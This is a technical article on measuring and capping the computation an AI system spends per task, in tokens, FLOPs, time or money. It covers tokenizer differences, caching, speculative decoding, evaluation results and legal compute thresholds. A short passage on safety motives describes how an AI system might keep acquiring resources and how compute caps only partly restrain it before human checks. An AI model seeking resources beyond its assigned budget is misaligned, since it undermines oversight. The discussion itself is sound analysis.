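# Choosing the unit of an inference budget: tokens, FLOPs, wall-clock time or dollars

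## What an inference budget limits, and the four units it can be set in

An inference budget limits how much computation an AI system may use on one task. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Many recent models solve harder problems when they work for longer, and some systems keep calling a model for hours, so the people who test, buy or oversee them often cap what a single task may use. They can set the cap in tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes; in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions or multiplications; in elapsed time; or in money.

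These units do not convert into one another at fixed rates. Generating 100,000 tokens takes almost nine times as much arithmetic on a model with 70 billion parameters (the weights set by training) as on one with 8 billion, while the time and price increase by other factors. The choice of unit therefore determines which systems count as equal under a budget and which parts of their work are not counted. Some budgets are hard caps, enforced by software outside the model that stops the run at the limit. Others are advisory, where the limit is given to the model, which paces its work accordingly but can exceed it.

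### How a model spends computation on a task

A language model does not take in text directly. A piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, and each model family has its own. The model then processes all the prompt's tokens together in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. Engineers call this phase prefill, and it ends with the first output token. After that comes decode, in which each forward pass takes in the newest token and produces the next one. An answer of 1,000 tokens thus needs about 1,000 passes, one after another. (Looped models, which run a token's internal state through the same layers several times before they write anything, do more work per token than this.)

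Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw on all the tokens before it, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. The server stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Every decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry, so each new token requires more reading than the last. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage the cache, says the total reading is proportional to TS + T² for a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens. Once the answer is much longer than the prompt, doubling its length roughly quadruples the reading.

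*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, whereas memory speed limits decode, because each decode step fetches the model's weights and the cache from memory and then does relatively little arithmetic with them. Servers compensate by processing a batch of requests together in one forward pass, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the now common scheme of continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves the batch after any step and a waiting one takes its place. A user's request therefore shares the machine with a changing set of other users' requests, which affects how fast it runs and what it costs to serve.

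Most tasks long enough to need a budget involve an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools. The software around the model, its harness, sends it the task. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a command that runs a test suite. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the entire history. This repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. If the server has kept the KV cache from the previous call, only the new tokens need to go through prefill. Separate requests that begin with the same prompt can also reuse the cache, and *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving at up to about 90 percent of the cost per token.

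### The arithmetic behind one token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. This applies to both input and output tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only those, called the active parameters.

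The formula's notation can be misread in two ways. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to this kind of accounting, points out that some papers count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves every figure, while chip makers count them as two. FLOPS with a capital S means operations per second and measures hardware speed.

The formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the context grows. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the missing FLOPs per token as 4 × layers × attention heads × head size × context length. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, attention takes about 2.6 million FLOPs per token for every token already in the context, while the parameters take a fixed 140 billion. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 2 percent. At about 53,000 tokens it equals the 2N FLOPs for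 the parameters, and at longer contexts it exceeds them.

The guide treats attention as a small correction while the text is shorter than twelve times the model's width, which is about 98,000 tokens here. That threshold is generous, because by the time this model has written that many tokens in one stretch, attention has added roughly nine-tenths as much arithmetic as the parameters have.

### One task in four units

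Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters writes 100,000 tokens on a task. The speed and price below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Unit | Amount | What the conversion from tokens requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | nothing, once the rule for counting is fixed |
| FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^16 | parameters used per token (70 billion) |
| Wall-clock time | 2,000 seconds | serving speed (50 tokens per second) |
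| Money | $0.10 | price ($1 per million tokens) |

The conversion to FLOPs, 2 × 70 billion × 100,000, requires the model's parameter count, which its developer may not publish. It also ignores attention. If the model generates all 100,000 tokens as one continuous text, attention adds another 1.3 × 10^16 FLOPs, nearly doubling the total. If it generates them as a hundred separate short answers, attention adds only about 1 percent.

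The conversion to time depends on how fast the server can read its memory. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations per second and could in principle perform 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs in 14 seconds. The run takes 2,000 seconds because the chips must read the model's weights from memory for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 140 gigabytes. By Erdil's figure, an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes, so two of them, each reading half the weights, need 21 milliseconds per pass. That allows about 48 tokens per second, before any delay from the KV cache or from traffic between the chips. More chips can make the run faster. In 2024 data that Erdil cites, the fastest provider on such hardware served Llama 3 70B, an openly available model of this size, at about 150 tokens per second.

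A budget in dollars depends on the provider's price, which depends in turn on how many requests share a batch. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental rate that Erdil assumes, keeping two H100s busy for 100,000 passes costs about $2.30. A provider that charges $0.10 for the same work covers the rent only if about two dozen requests share each pass. In Erdil's simplest model, with short contexts, a server can add requests without slowing any of them until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights from memory, which happens at around 300 requests on an H100. Up to that point, each extra request lowers the cost per token without changing the model, the answer or the number of FLOPs per token.

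A budget set in tokens, as in the first row of the table, also has to specify which tokens count. Suppose the model writes its 100,000 tokens as an agent, in 50 calls of 2,000 tokens each, and ignore the prompt and the tools' output. Each call starts by reading the history so far, so the calls read 2.45 million tokens in all. The run therefore uses 100,000 tokens if the budget counts only output, or 2.55 million if it also counts input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, counts an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached input token as one-tenth of a fresh one. By that rule, with the whole history cached, the run uses the equivalent of 445,000 fresh input tokens.

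### Who caps a task, and why

Evaluators set budget caps because a test's result depends on the cap. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, says that a score on Cybench, a set of security challenges, "measures the budget as much as the model" when it is reported without a budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in cybersecurity tests summarised in its *More compute, more capability*. About 8 percent of tasks were solved only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. For one recent model, that length rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million.

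A fair comparison thus needs equal budgets, but these are hard to match across published evaluations. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind some of these results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They counted input, output and reasoning tokens, but not the tokens of a separate model that graded answers. They compared these budgets with earlier limits set in output tokens, turns of the agent loop or clock time. For two benchmarks they had no conversion formula, so they measured how many tokens the models in their own runs had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them.

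Customers want a limit on their bills. In June 2026, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agents which call a model repeatedly had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed. Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). A monthly limit does not stop one task from using all of it, so companies also need a limit on each run. Docker, which makes tools for running software, lets users of its agent software cap a run by money, tokens, time or any combination of these, but not by FLOPs. Anthropic offers a dollar cap per session, which it calculates from its public list prices. Many firms still have no such limit. Of the 107 enterprises in a survey covered by *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), 30 percent relied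 on caps or throttling built into their platforms, and 21 percent only looked at the logs afterwards.

The third motive is safety, and it predates today's agents. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) contrasted two ways very capable AI might develop. In the dangerous one, a system acquires its own long-range goals and makes plans of global scope. In the other, systems explore solutions to problems people give them, "perform computations using assigned resources", and then deliver an answer. A year later, in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) collected research problems for a similar design, an artificial general intelligence that carries out its users' short-term goals rather than open-ended plans. The reasoning is that if more effort can always serve a goal a little better, the system has reason to keep acquiring resources, whereas a bounded task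 can be finished. A forum essay, *The advantage of not being open-ended*, proposes an explicit budget in which each task gets a finite amount of some resource, such as time, along with completion criteria that the computer can always check.

How much protection such a limit gives is debatable. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that competition already pushes developers toward such limits, because systems must deliver results "in bounded times and with bounded resources" and the pressure to cut costs removes activity that does not serve the task. This argument depends on what developers find profitable, so it offers little reassurance about a system whose developer can afford waste. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, agrees that a system with limited tasks may need only limited powers, but warns that good limits are harder to design than they look. More capability is useful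 for almost any goal, so a system has a reason to acquire it. A cap on computation also limits effort but not consequences, since a command that deletes a database takes very few tokens to write. The cap still restricts how long a system can search and plan before someone checks its work, provided that the count covers the searching and planning. "Assigned resources" does not specify which resources to count, or in what unit.

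### Two tests for a unit

These purposes ask for different things, but all of them run into the same two difficulties, and each supplies a test.

The first test is comparability, or whether the same number allows a similar amount of work on different systems. In the 2024 figures that Erdil cites, the fastest provider of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 delivered about 400 tokens per second at 20 cents per million tokens, compared with 150 tokens per second and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version. If each model is given 100,000 tokens, the larger one performs almost nine times as many FLOPs, takes 2.7 times as long and costs 4.5 times as much. Equalising any one of the four quantities leaves the other three unequal, so each unit produces a different comparison. Which inequality is tolerable depends on the purpose. A customer comparing two products may care only about the price, while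 current prices matter little to someone who wants to know what a model could do for a well-funded attacker.

The second test is whether work can shift to places that the unit does not count. If developers tune a system to do well under a token cap, methods that save tokens will spread, including those that move computation into a tool or a second model, even if nobody intends this. The rules of *Agent in a Bottle* prevent some of these shifts. Each agent has 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours. It may call its own model as a subordinate, but those calls draw on the same token budget, and it may not call any other model. It also has its own graphics processor and eight processor cores, and programs that run there use no tokens, so only the ten-hour limit restricts them.

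A dollar budget can also leave out some costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, plots performance on one benchmark against two versions of a dollar budget per task. The first counts only the model's tokens, and the second adds fees for web searches and for looking up who owns an internet domain. The same run by an agent that relies on paid searches therefore costs less under the first version than under the second.

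## The case for tokens, and how tokenizers weaken it

Published evaluations state token limits more often than any other resource limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 descriptions of how other groups had run the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 31 percent stated a token limit, 23 percent a wall-clock time limit and 7 percent a spending limit.

The text and the tokenizer determine a token count exactly, so nothing has to be estimated, and providers return the count with every response. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, takes its counts for proprietary models from the usage and counting services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A harness only has to add up the counts after each call and stop the run when the total reaches the cap, though this relies on the provider's figures being correct. Because a model works token by token, the harness can also tell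 it how many tokens remain so that it can pace its output, whereas the model has no comparable way to track its own FLOPs.

A token count also doesn't depend on how busy the server is. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) proves that no meter can have all three of these properties: the amounts for separate requests add up to the amount for all of them, a request's amount doesn't depend on what else the server is running, and the total matches the resources used. Requests in a batch share each reading of the weights, so ten served together use less than the same ten served one at a time. A meter with the first two properties assigns both workloads the same amount, so it must be wrong about at least one.

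Token counts do not closely track resource use. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a single card, Aun and colleagues calculate that an output token costs 22.5 times as much when a request runs alone as when 70 requests share the batch. This mismatch is a serious flaw for billing but closer to an advantage for testing, because a run gets the same allowance at quiet and busy hours. Time is also a poor substitute for token counts. When *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design algorithms, ranked eleven models by average time and by average tokens, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47.

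### AISI's token budgets

The fullest use of token caps so far is AISI's work in 2026. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. In the main experiment, each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submission was correct, and five times with only an acknowledgement. Each attempt allowed up to 999 submissions. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so a run could continue far beyond the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

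The researchers recorded the token count at which each attempt reached its best score. One long run therefore also gives the result for every smaller token cap, provided the model would have worked the same way under that cap. A model that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

The gains varied widely. On twelve problems from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, gained only 0.3 points from a budget more than 600 times the usual one. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, also gained 0.3 points, but its usual limit was already 16 million tokens. Increases at smaller budgets help software tasks considerably.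 AISI puts the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens at about 25 percent across two software benchmarks.

In cybersecurity, about 8 percent of tasks were solved only at 10 million tokens or more. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains such smooth curves by showing that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore has something like a threshold, and a larger budget passes more thresholds. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because token needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. AISI found that they run from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions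 for an hour's and billions for a week's.

This changes the headline measure of progress, which is the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. For the best current models, that length rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extends a fitted curve beyond the tasks that support it. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

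AISI still kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its regular trend so that results would stay comparable over time. It explains that without a cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

All of this is strong evidence that the size of a cap matters, but much weaker evidence for any particular unit. For a single model on a fixed set-up, a budget in FLOPs or dollars would produce a similar rising curve, since more tokens mean more of both. The choice of unit matters when comparing different models. In the main experiment, tokenizer differences are unlikely to explain the finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens, because the three Claude models shared one tokenizer and the three GPT models shared another. The finding might not hold per dollar or per FLOP, which the study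 did not test. Comparisons over several years also can't assume that the tokenizer stays the same.

### Why the same text gives different counts

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts with a large sample of text split into single characters or bytes. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary, the list of all pieces, reaches a chosen size. If the sample is full of the words "low", "lower" and "slow", the program soon merges "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w". The resulting tokenizer splits "lowest" into four tokens: "low", "e", "s" and "t". If the sample also had many superlatives, the program would create the piece "est", and "lowest" would take two tokens.

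The count thus depends on the sample, the vocabulary size and the rules for applying the merges. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) isolated the effect of the sample by training tokenizers with the same method, 50,000 pieces and the same volume of text, varying only the share of French in a French and English mix. A French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English counterpart when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Adding French beyond that helped little and increased the token count for English.

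*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers from current model families on eight kinds of text, using 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each kind. For essays, technical papers, code, web pages and two other kinds, the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent between the highest and lowest tokenizers. For emojis and long strings of digits, it differed by 100 percent. Token counts vary even between generations of one model family. A short sentence about a fox and a hedgehog takes 18 tokens in the first two generations of Llama, 15 in the third and 16 in the fourth.

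As a check on its method, *OckBench* ran one model's complete outputs, including long reasoning, through the tokenizers of several mainstream models, and the totals differed by at most 10 percent. This is compatible with the larger differences that Roberts and colleagues found, because they compare extremes across more varied text. Aun and colleagues found a spread of 1.22 times on ordinary English across sixteen tokenizers, and between 1.09 and 1.21 times on every programming language they tried across ten tokenizers. For agents that write code and reason in English, it is therefore fair to expect a gap of 10 to 20 percent between most pairs of models.

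Recent Claude models use more tokens for the same English text than the other models tested. Serval counted a set of English news articles with seven current tokenizers. Six gave between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, while the one shared by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 gave 84,000. The Claude count came from Anthropic's counting service, which returns estimates. Under equal token caps, these Claude models can therefore read and write about 37 percent less English than the others.

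### Languages other than English

The gaps are wider for text that is not in English. Serval measures a premium, which is the number of tokens a translation needs divided by the number the English original needs with the same tokenizer. The table gives the lowest and highest premiums he found among current tokenizers. The last column shows how many tokens of the English original would fit under a 100,000-token cap after translation.

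| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium | English equivalent of a 100,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 (Mistral's Tekken) | 1.58 (Llama 3) | 76,000 to 63,000 |
| Chinese, simplified | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Tekken) | 105,000 to 71,000 |
| Arabic | 1.30 (Tekken) | 1.73 (Llama 3) | 77,000 to 58,000 |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) | 75,000 to 22,000 |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Tekken) | 41,000 to 7,000 |

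Some of the extra tokens in French come from the translations themselves, which are 1.18 times as long in characters. The rest come from tokenizers splitting French into shorter pieces, which multiplies the token count by a further 1.11 (Tekken) to 1.33 (Llama 3).

For comparisons between models, the range within each row matters more than the premium itself. No single allowance per language can correct for the premium, because it varies by tokenizer. Raising the cap for French by 40 percent would work only if every tokenizer needed 40 percent more tokens for French than for English. Of these tokenizers, Tekken has the lowest premium for French and by far the highest for Khmer. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found similar variation with 120 short texts that teach programming. Bengali versions took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer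 and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. The alphabet is not a reliable guide to the premium either. Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added marks, had the highest premium of the five languages with GPT-4o's tokenizer, at 2.37.

### A new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

The simplest example of the problem is a change of tokenizer within one product line. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 at the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but warned that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, through both tokenizers. The old tokenizer produced 5,039 tokens and the new one 7,335, or 1.46 times as many.

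A fixed cap then holds only 5,039/7,335 of the text it held before, or about 31 percent less. To fit the same text, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would have to rise to 3.64 million. The loss depends heavily on the text. For a 30-page PDF, Willison measured a ratio of only 1.08, which means a cap holds about 7 percent less. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, studied over a million requests from users of the model marketplace OpenRouter who had switched from the old version to the new one. He estimated that token counts rose by 42 to 45 percent for short prompts and 32 to 34 percent for those above 10,000 tokens. His estimates are probably a better guide for a typical agent than either of Willison's texts, because they come from real use, most of it related to programming.

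How many calls an agent loses also depends on which tokens the cap counts. The agent in the earlier example makes 50 calls of 2,000 tokens each and re-reads its history every time. With Willison's ratio of 1.46, a cap of 100,000 output tokens stops it after 34 calls. A cap of 2.55 million tokens that includes input, which used to allow the same 50 calls, now allows 41. The loss is smaller because the last calls, which are the ones cut, would have re-read the longest history.

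AISI's figures give a rough idea of how much a tokenizer change could affect a test result. Its frontier horizon grew sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours, when the budget grew twentyfold. If the horizon grows steadily in between, a model whose tokenizer produces 1.46 times as many tokens for the same work would show a horizon about 22 percent shorter under the same cap. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, that amounts to between one and two months of progress. The error is modest compared with the effect of the cap's size, but it is systematic, so repeated attempts don't average it out as they do random variation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a finding that this random variation can be considerable, with two identical runs of one prompt differing as much as thirtyfold in tokens.

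A new model may also write more or less than its predecessor. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, but that its token use improved at every setting on an internal coding test. If so, an agent may still finish a task within the old cap, even though the new tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text. An evaluator who sees only the total can't tell whether the model reasoned more briefly or the tokenizer split the text into fewer tokens.

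### Correcting for the tokenizer

Counting characters or bytes is the most direct remedy. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that a text's byte count is the same whichever tokenizer is used, and anyone who has the text can repeat the count. But often only the provider has the full text. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model by default returns its reasoning with the text left blank, so a customer sees a token count but cannot count the characters. Counting bytes also favours some scripts, since the standard encoding stores a plain English letter in one byte and a Khmer or Tamil letter in three.

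When models use different tokenizers, neither a token cap nor a byte cap equalizes both the number of forward passes and the amount of text. An ordinary model makes one forward pass per output token, so a token cap also limits the number of passes, however finely the tokenizer splits the text. A byte cap fixes the amount of text but lets the number of passes vary. A current Claude model uses 84,000 tokens for a text that takes other models about 53,000, so it would make 58 percent more passes than they would under equal byte caps and write 37 percent less text under equal token caps.

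Schaeffer and Koyejo found a similar problem in bits per byte, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers divide the total prediction error by the number of bytes to remove the tokenizer's influence. But the result equals the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the error per token, and the tokenizer affects both. Models that had learned nothing should have scored the same, but on English web text, those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best.

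Aun and colleagues give a lower bound on the error when a meter is meant to measure computing resources but charges by content alone. If a language's premiums differ between models by a factor of k, the charge is wrong by at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) for at least one model. With the premiums they measured, that error is at least 14 percent for Malay and 68 percent for Tamil. So a cap on content is useful for someone who wants to know how much a model can read and write, but misleading for someone who wants to know how much computation it used.

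A common reference tokenizer keeps tokens as the unit but counts them the same way for every model. Roberts and colleagues convert the context windows of different models into the number of Llama 3 tokens that an essay of the same length would take, and they call the choice of Llama 3 arbitrary. OpenRouter's simpler rule counts every four printable characters of basic English text as one token and every other character as one token each. Summerville used this rule to separate the effect of the tokenizer from the model's behaviour. By this count, the median answer to a short prompt was 62 percent shorter with Opus 4.7, a change that the company's native token counts would have partly hidden. Any reference tokenizer still favours some kinds of text over others. Llama 3 has the highest French premium in Serval's comparison, and OpenRouter's rule counts each accented letter as a full token. A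 reference count, like a byte count, also requires the full text, including any hidden reasoning.

A correction factor for each model avoids that obstacle, because it multiplies the count that the provider already reports. However, a single factor can't fit every kind of text. An evaluator who had raised all caps for Opus 4.7 by 1.35, the top of Anthropic's range, would have set them 25 percent too high for text like Willison's PDF and 7 percent too low for text like the system prompt. A better method is to measure the factor on the benchmark itself by recounting transcripts from earlier runs with the new tokenizer, since they contain the kind of text its tasks produce. Anthropic's counting service is free, and Serval used it to count tokens in 7,991 sentences. For tests in English and code, a native token cap published with such a factor is probably the most practical choice. The evaluator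 also has to specify which tokens count, because, as *DecompGym* notes, providers define cached input and reasoning tokens differently.

Aun and colleagues take correction factors much further. For each model, they publish coefficients that convert input tokens, output tokens and context length into a common unit, defined as the work of producing one token on a particular 8-billion-parameter model under stated conditions. They tested this in a simulation, calibrated on real hardware, in which five customers shared servers running four models. When customers paid by plain token count, the most overcharged paid 7.4 times as much per unit of processor time as the most undercharged. With the new unit, the ratio was 2.4. The coefficients depend on how many parameters the model uses per token and how its attention layers work, and for a closed model only the developer can supply those details.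 The new unit is therefore a measure of computation that uses token counts as an input.

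## The case for FLOPs, and how serving software changes the count

A token cap counts a forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model the same as one of a 70-billion-parameter model, while a FLOP cap accounts for the difference in computation. With a budget of 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, and ignoring attention, the larger model can process 100,000 tokens and the smaller one 875,000. A FLOP cap also removes the distortion caused by different tokenizers, because it counts any extra passes a tokenizer causes as extra work.

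Researchers can also add up FLOPs across different models. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics system in which one language model plans and writes solutions while a second model scores each step. They sum the FLOPs of all calls to both models, weighting each call by the model's size. With a token cap, they would have had to decide separately how much a token read by the scoring model should count.

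One reason to report FLOPs instead of wall-clock time is that the count does not depend on the hardware. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of efficient training methods, gives this reason but adds that FLOPs miss most of what determines cost and running time. The count also does not depend on prices or batch size, since a token needs the same multiplications whether its request runs alone or alongside seventy others.

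### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use FLOPs to regulate training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives these reasons for choosing compute: developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can potentially check it, and it correlates with both capability and expense.

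Both thresholds apply to training, so a model just below them can use any amount of computation per task once trained. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that extra inference may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities, but they leave it outside the thresholds because it happens downstream of the developers the thresholds are aimed at. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft policy report for California that the growing effect of inference may mean some models below a training threshold should be included.

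EU rules do count inference when its output feeds training. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible.

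In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting inference speed to 10^20 FLOPs per second and the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOPs. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include in that total the training of every network involved and any other computation whose result could have changed the output.

Neither limit would stop an ordinary task. The 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs in the example above are about one seventy-billionth of the total limit, and the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their rated peak. A system running at the full permitted speed would need 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. The limits apply to the largest systems because they are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre also suggests chips that need new permission after performing a licensed amount of inference, measured "in time,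 or FLOPs, or possibly tokens", which would be closer to a per-task cap. He also wants a standards body to define how to count the compute used in running models, which matters because the count can differ widely for the same answer.

### Design FLOPs and executed FLOPs

"FLOPs" can refer to two quantities. Design FLOPs are the operations a model's architecture implies for a given input and output, which for a language model is about 2N per token plus attention. Executed FLOPs are the operations the chips actually perform.

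For training, the European Commission accepts either an architecture-based or a hardware-based estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 percent. The architecture-based method multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, because learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. By this method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By this method, training an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

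The two methods usually agree for training. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the counts differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some inputs. The methods can disagree when a training program discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, as programs often do. The Commission lets providers leave this repeated work out of the count. A design count can also be ambiguous. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that a widely used NVIDIA library offers several ways of computing one standard operation, and these need different numbers of FLOPs for the same network.

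In inference the gap can be far wider, because serving software skips some operations, adds others and makes some of them cheaper.

### Prompt caching

A server that keeps the KV cache between an agent's calls skips prefill for the history those calls share. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it.

The agent in the earlier example runs on a dense 70-billion-parameter model and writes 100,000 tokens in 50 calls. If the server keeps nothing between calls, the model processes 2.55 million tokens in total, which takes about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOPs with attention included. If the server caches the whole history, the model processes each token once, which takes about 2.7 × 10^16 FLOPs. The agent writes the same text in both cases, but the first run takes about 21 times as many FLOPs.

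The amount of work an agent can do under a cap on executed FLOPs would therefore depend on whether the cache is kept from one call to the next. If the server deletes the cache to make room for other users, or because the agent has waited a long time for a tool, the next call has to process the history again. The agent would then use up its budget sooner for reasons unrelated to the model or the task.

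### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding adds operations to save time. It spreads each fetch of the large model's weights over several tokens of the same answer. A small draft model writes the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all in one forward pass, as it would a prompt, and makes its own prediction at each position. The server keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the large model's prediction and discards the rest.

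Suppose the draft model writes four tokens. The large model processes five positions: the last confirmed token and the four drafts. If only the first two drafts match, the pass produces three tokens, those two and the large model's own choice for the next position. Processing five positions for three tokens takes 1.67 times the large model's usual FLOPs per token. With a 70-billion-parameter large model, a 1-billion-parameter draft model adds about 2 percent of that usual figure. The answer still arrives sooner, because the server fetches the large model's weights once instead of three times. But under a cap on executed FLOPs, a run that would normally reach 100,000 tokens would stop at about 60,000.

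Current systems discard much more. *MoE-Spec* (McDanel, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an established method called EAGLE on three mixture-of-experts models. EAGLE drafts a tree of 63 tokens, with several alternatives for each position, and the large model checks the whole tree at once. The large model accepted between 1.4 and 4.2 tokens per pass on average, depending on the model and the task, so it checked between 15 and 45 drafted tokens for each one it accepted. Generation ran 1.0 to 2.3 times as fast as without drafts.

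The operator chooses the size of the tree. On the smallest of the three models, the speedup peaked at 1.95 times with 31 drafted tokens and fell to 1.85 times with 255, partly because larger trees use more experts. With the larger tree, the model checks about eight times as many drafted tokens per pass but generates text slightly more slowly.

The best setting also depends on how busy the server is, since drafts add little time only while the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. Erdil estimates that an H100 runs out of spare capacity at around 300 requests per batch. With 63 drafted tokens per request, it runs out at about five requests. An operator therefore has reason to shorten drafts at busy hours, which would make executed FLOPs vary with server load even though design FLOPs do not.

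The table combines caching and drafting for the 50-call agent, assuming the large model checks 63 positions for every three tokens produced. It leaves out the draft model's work.

| How the server runs the task | Executed FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Full cache, no drafts | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| No cache between calls, no drafts | 5.8 × 10^17 |
| Full cache, with drafts | 5.7 × 10^17 |
| No cache between calls, with drafts | 1.1 × 10^18 |

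The highest figure is about 41 times the lowest for the same 100,000 tokens. The two middle rows are almost equal, although the server with a cache and drafts would finish much sooner.

### Quantization

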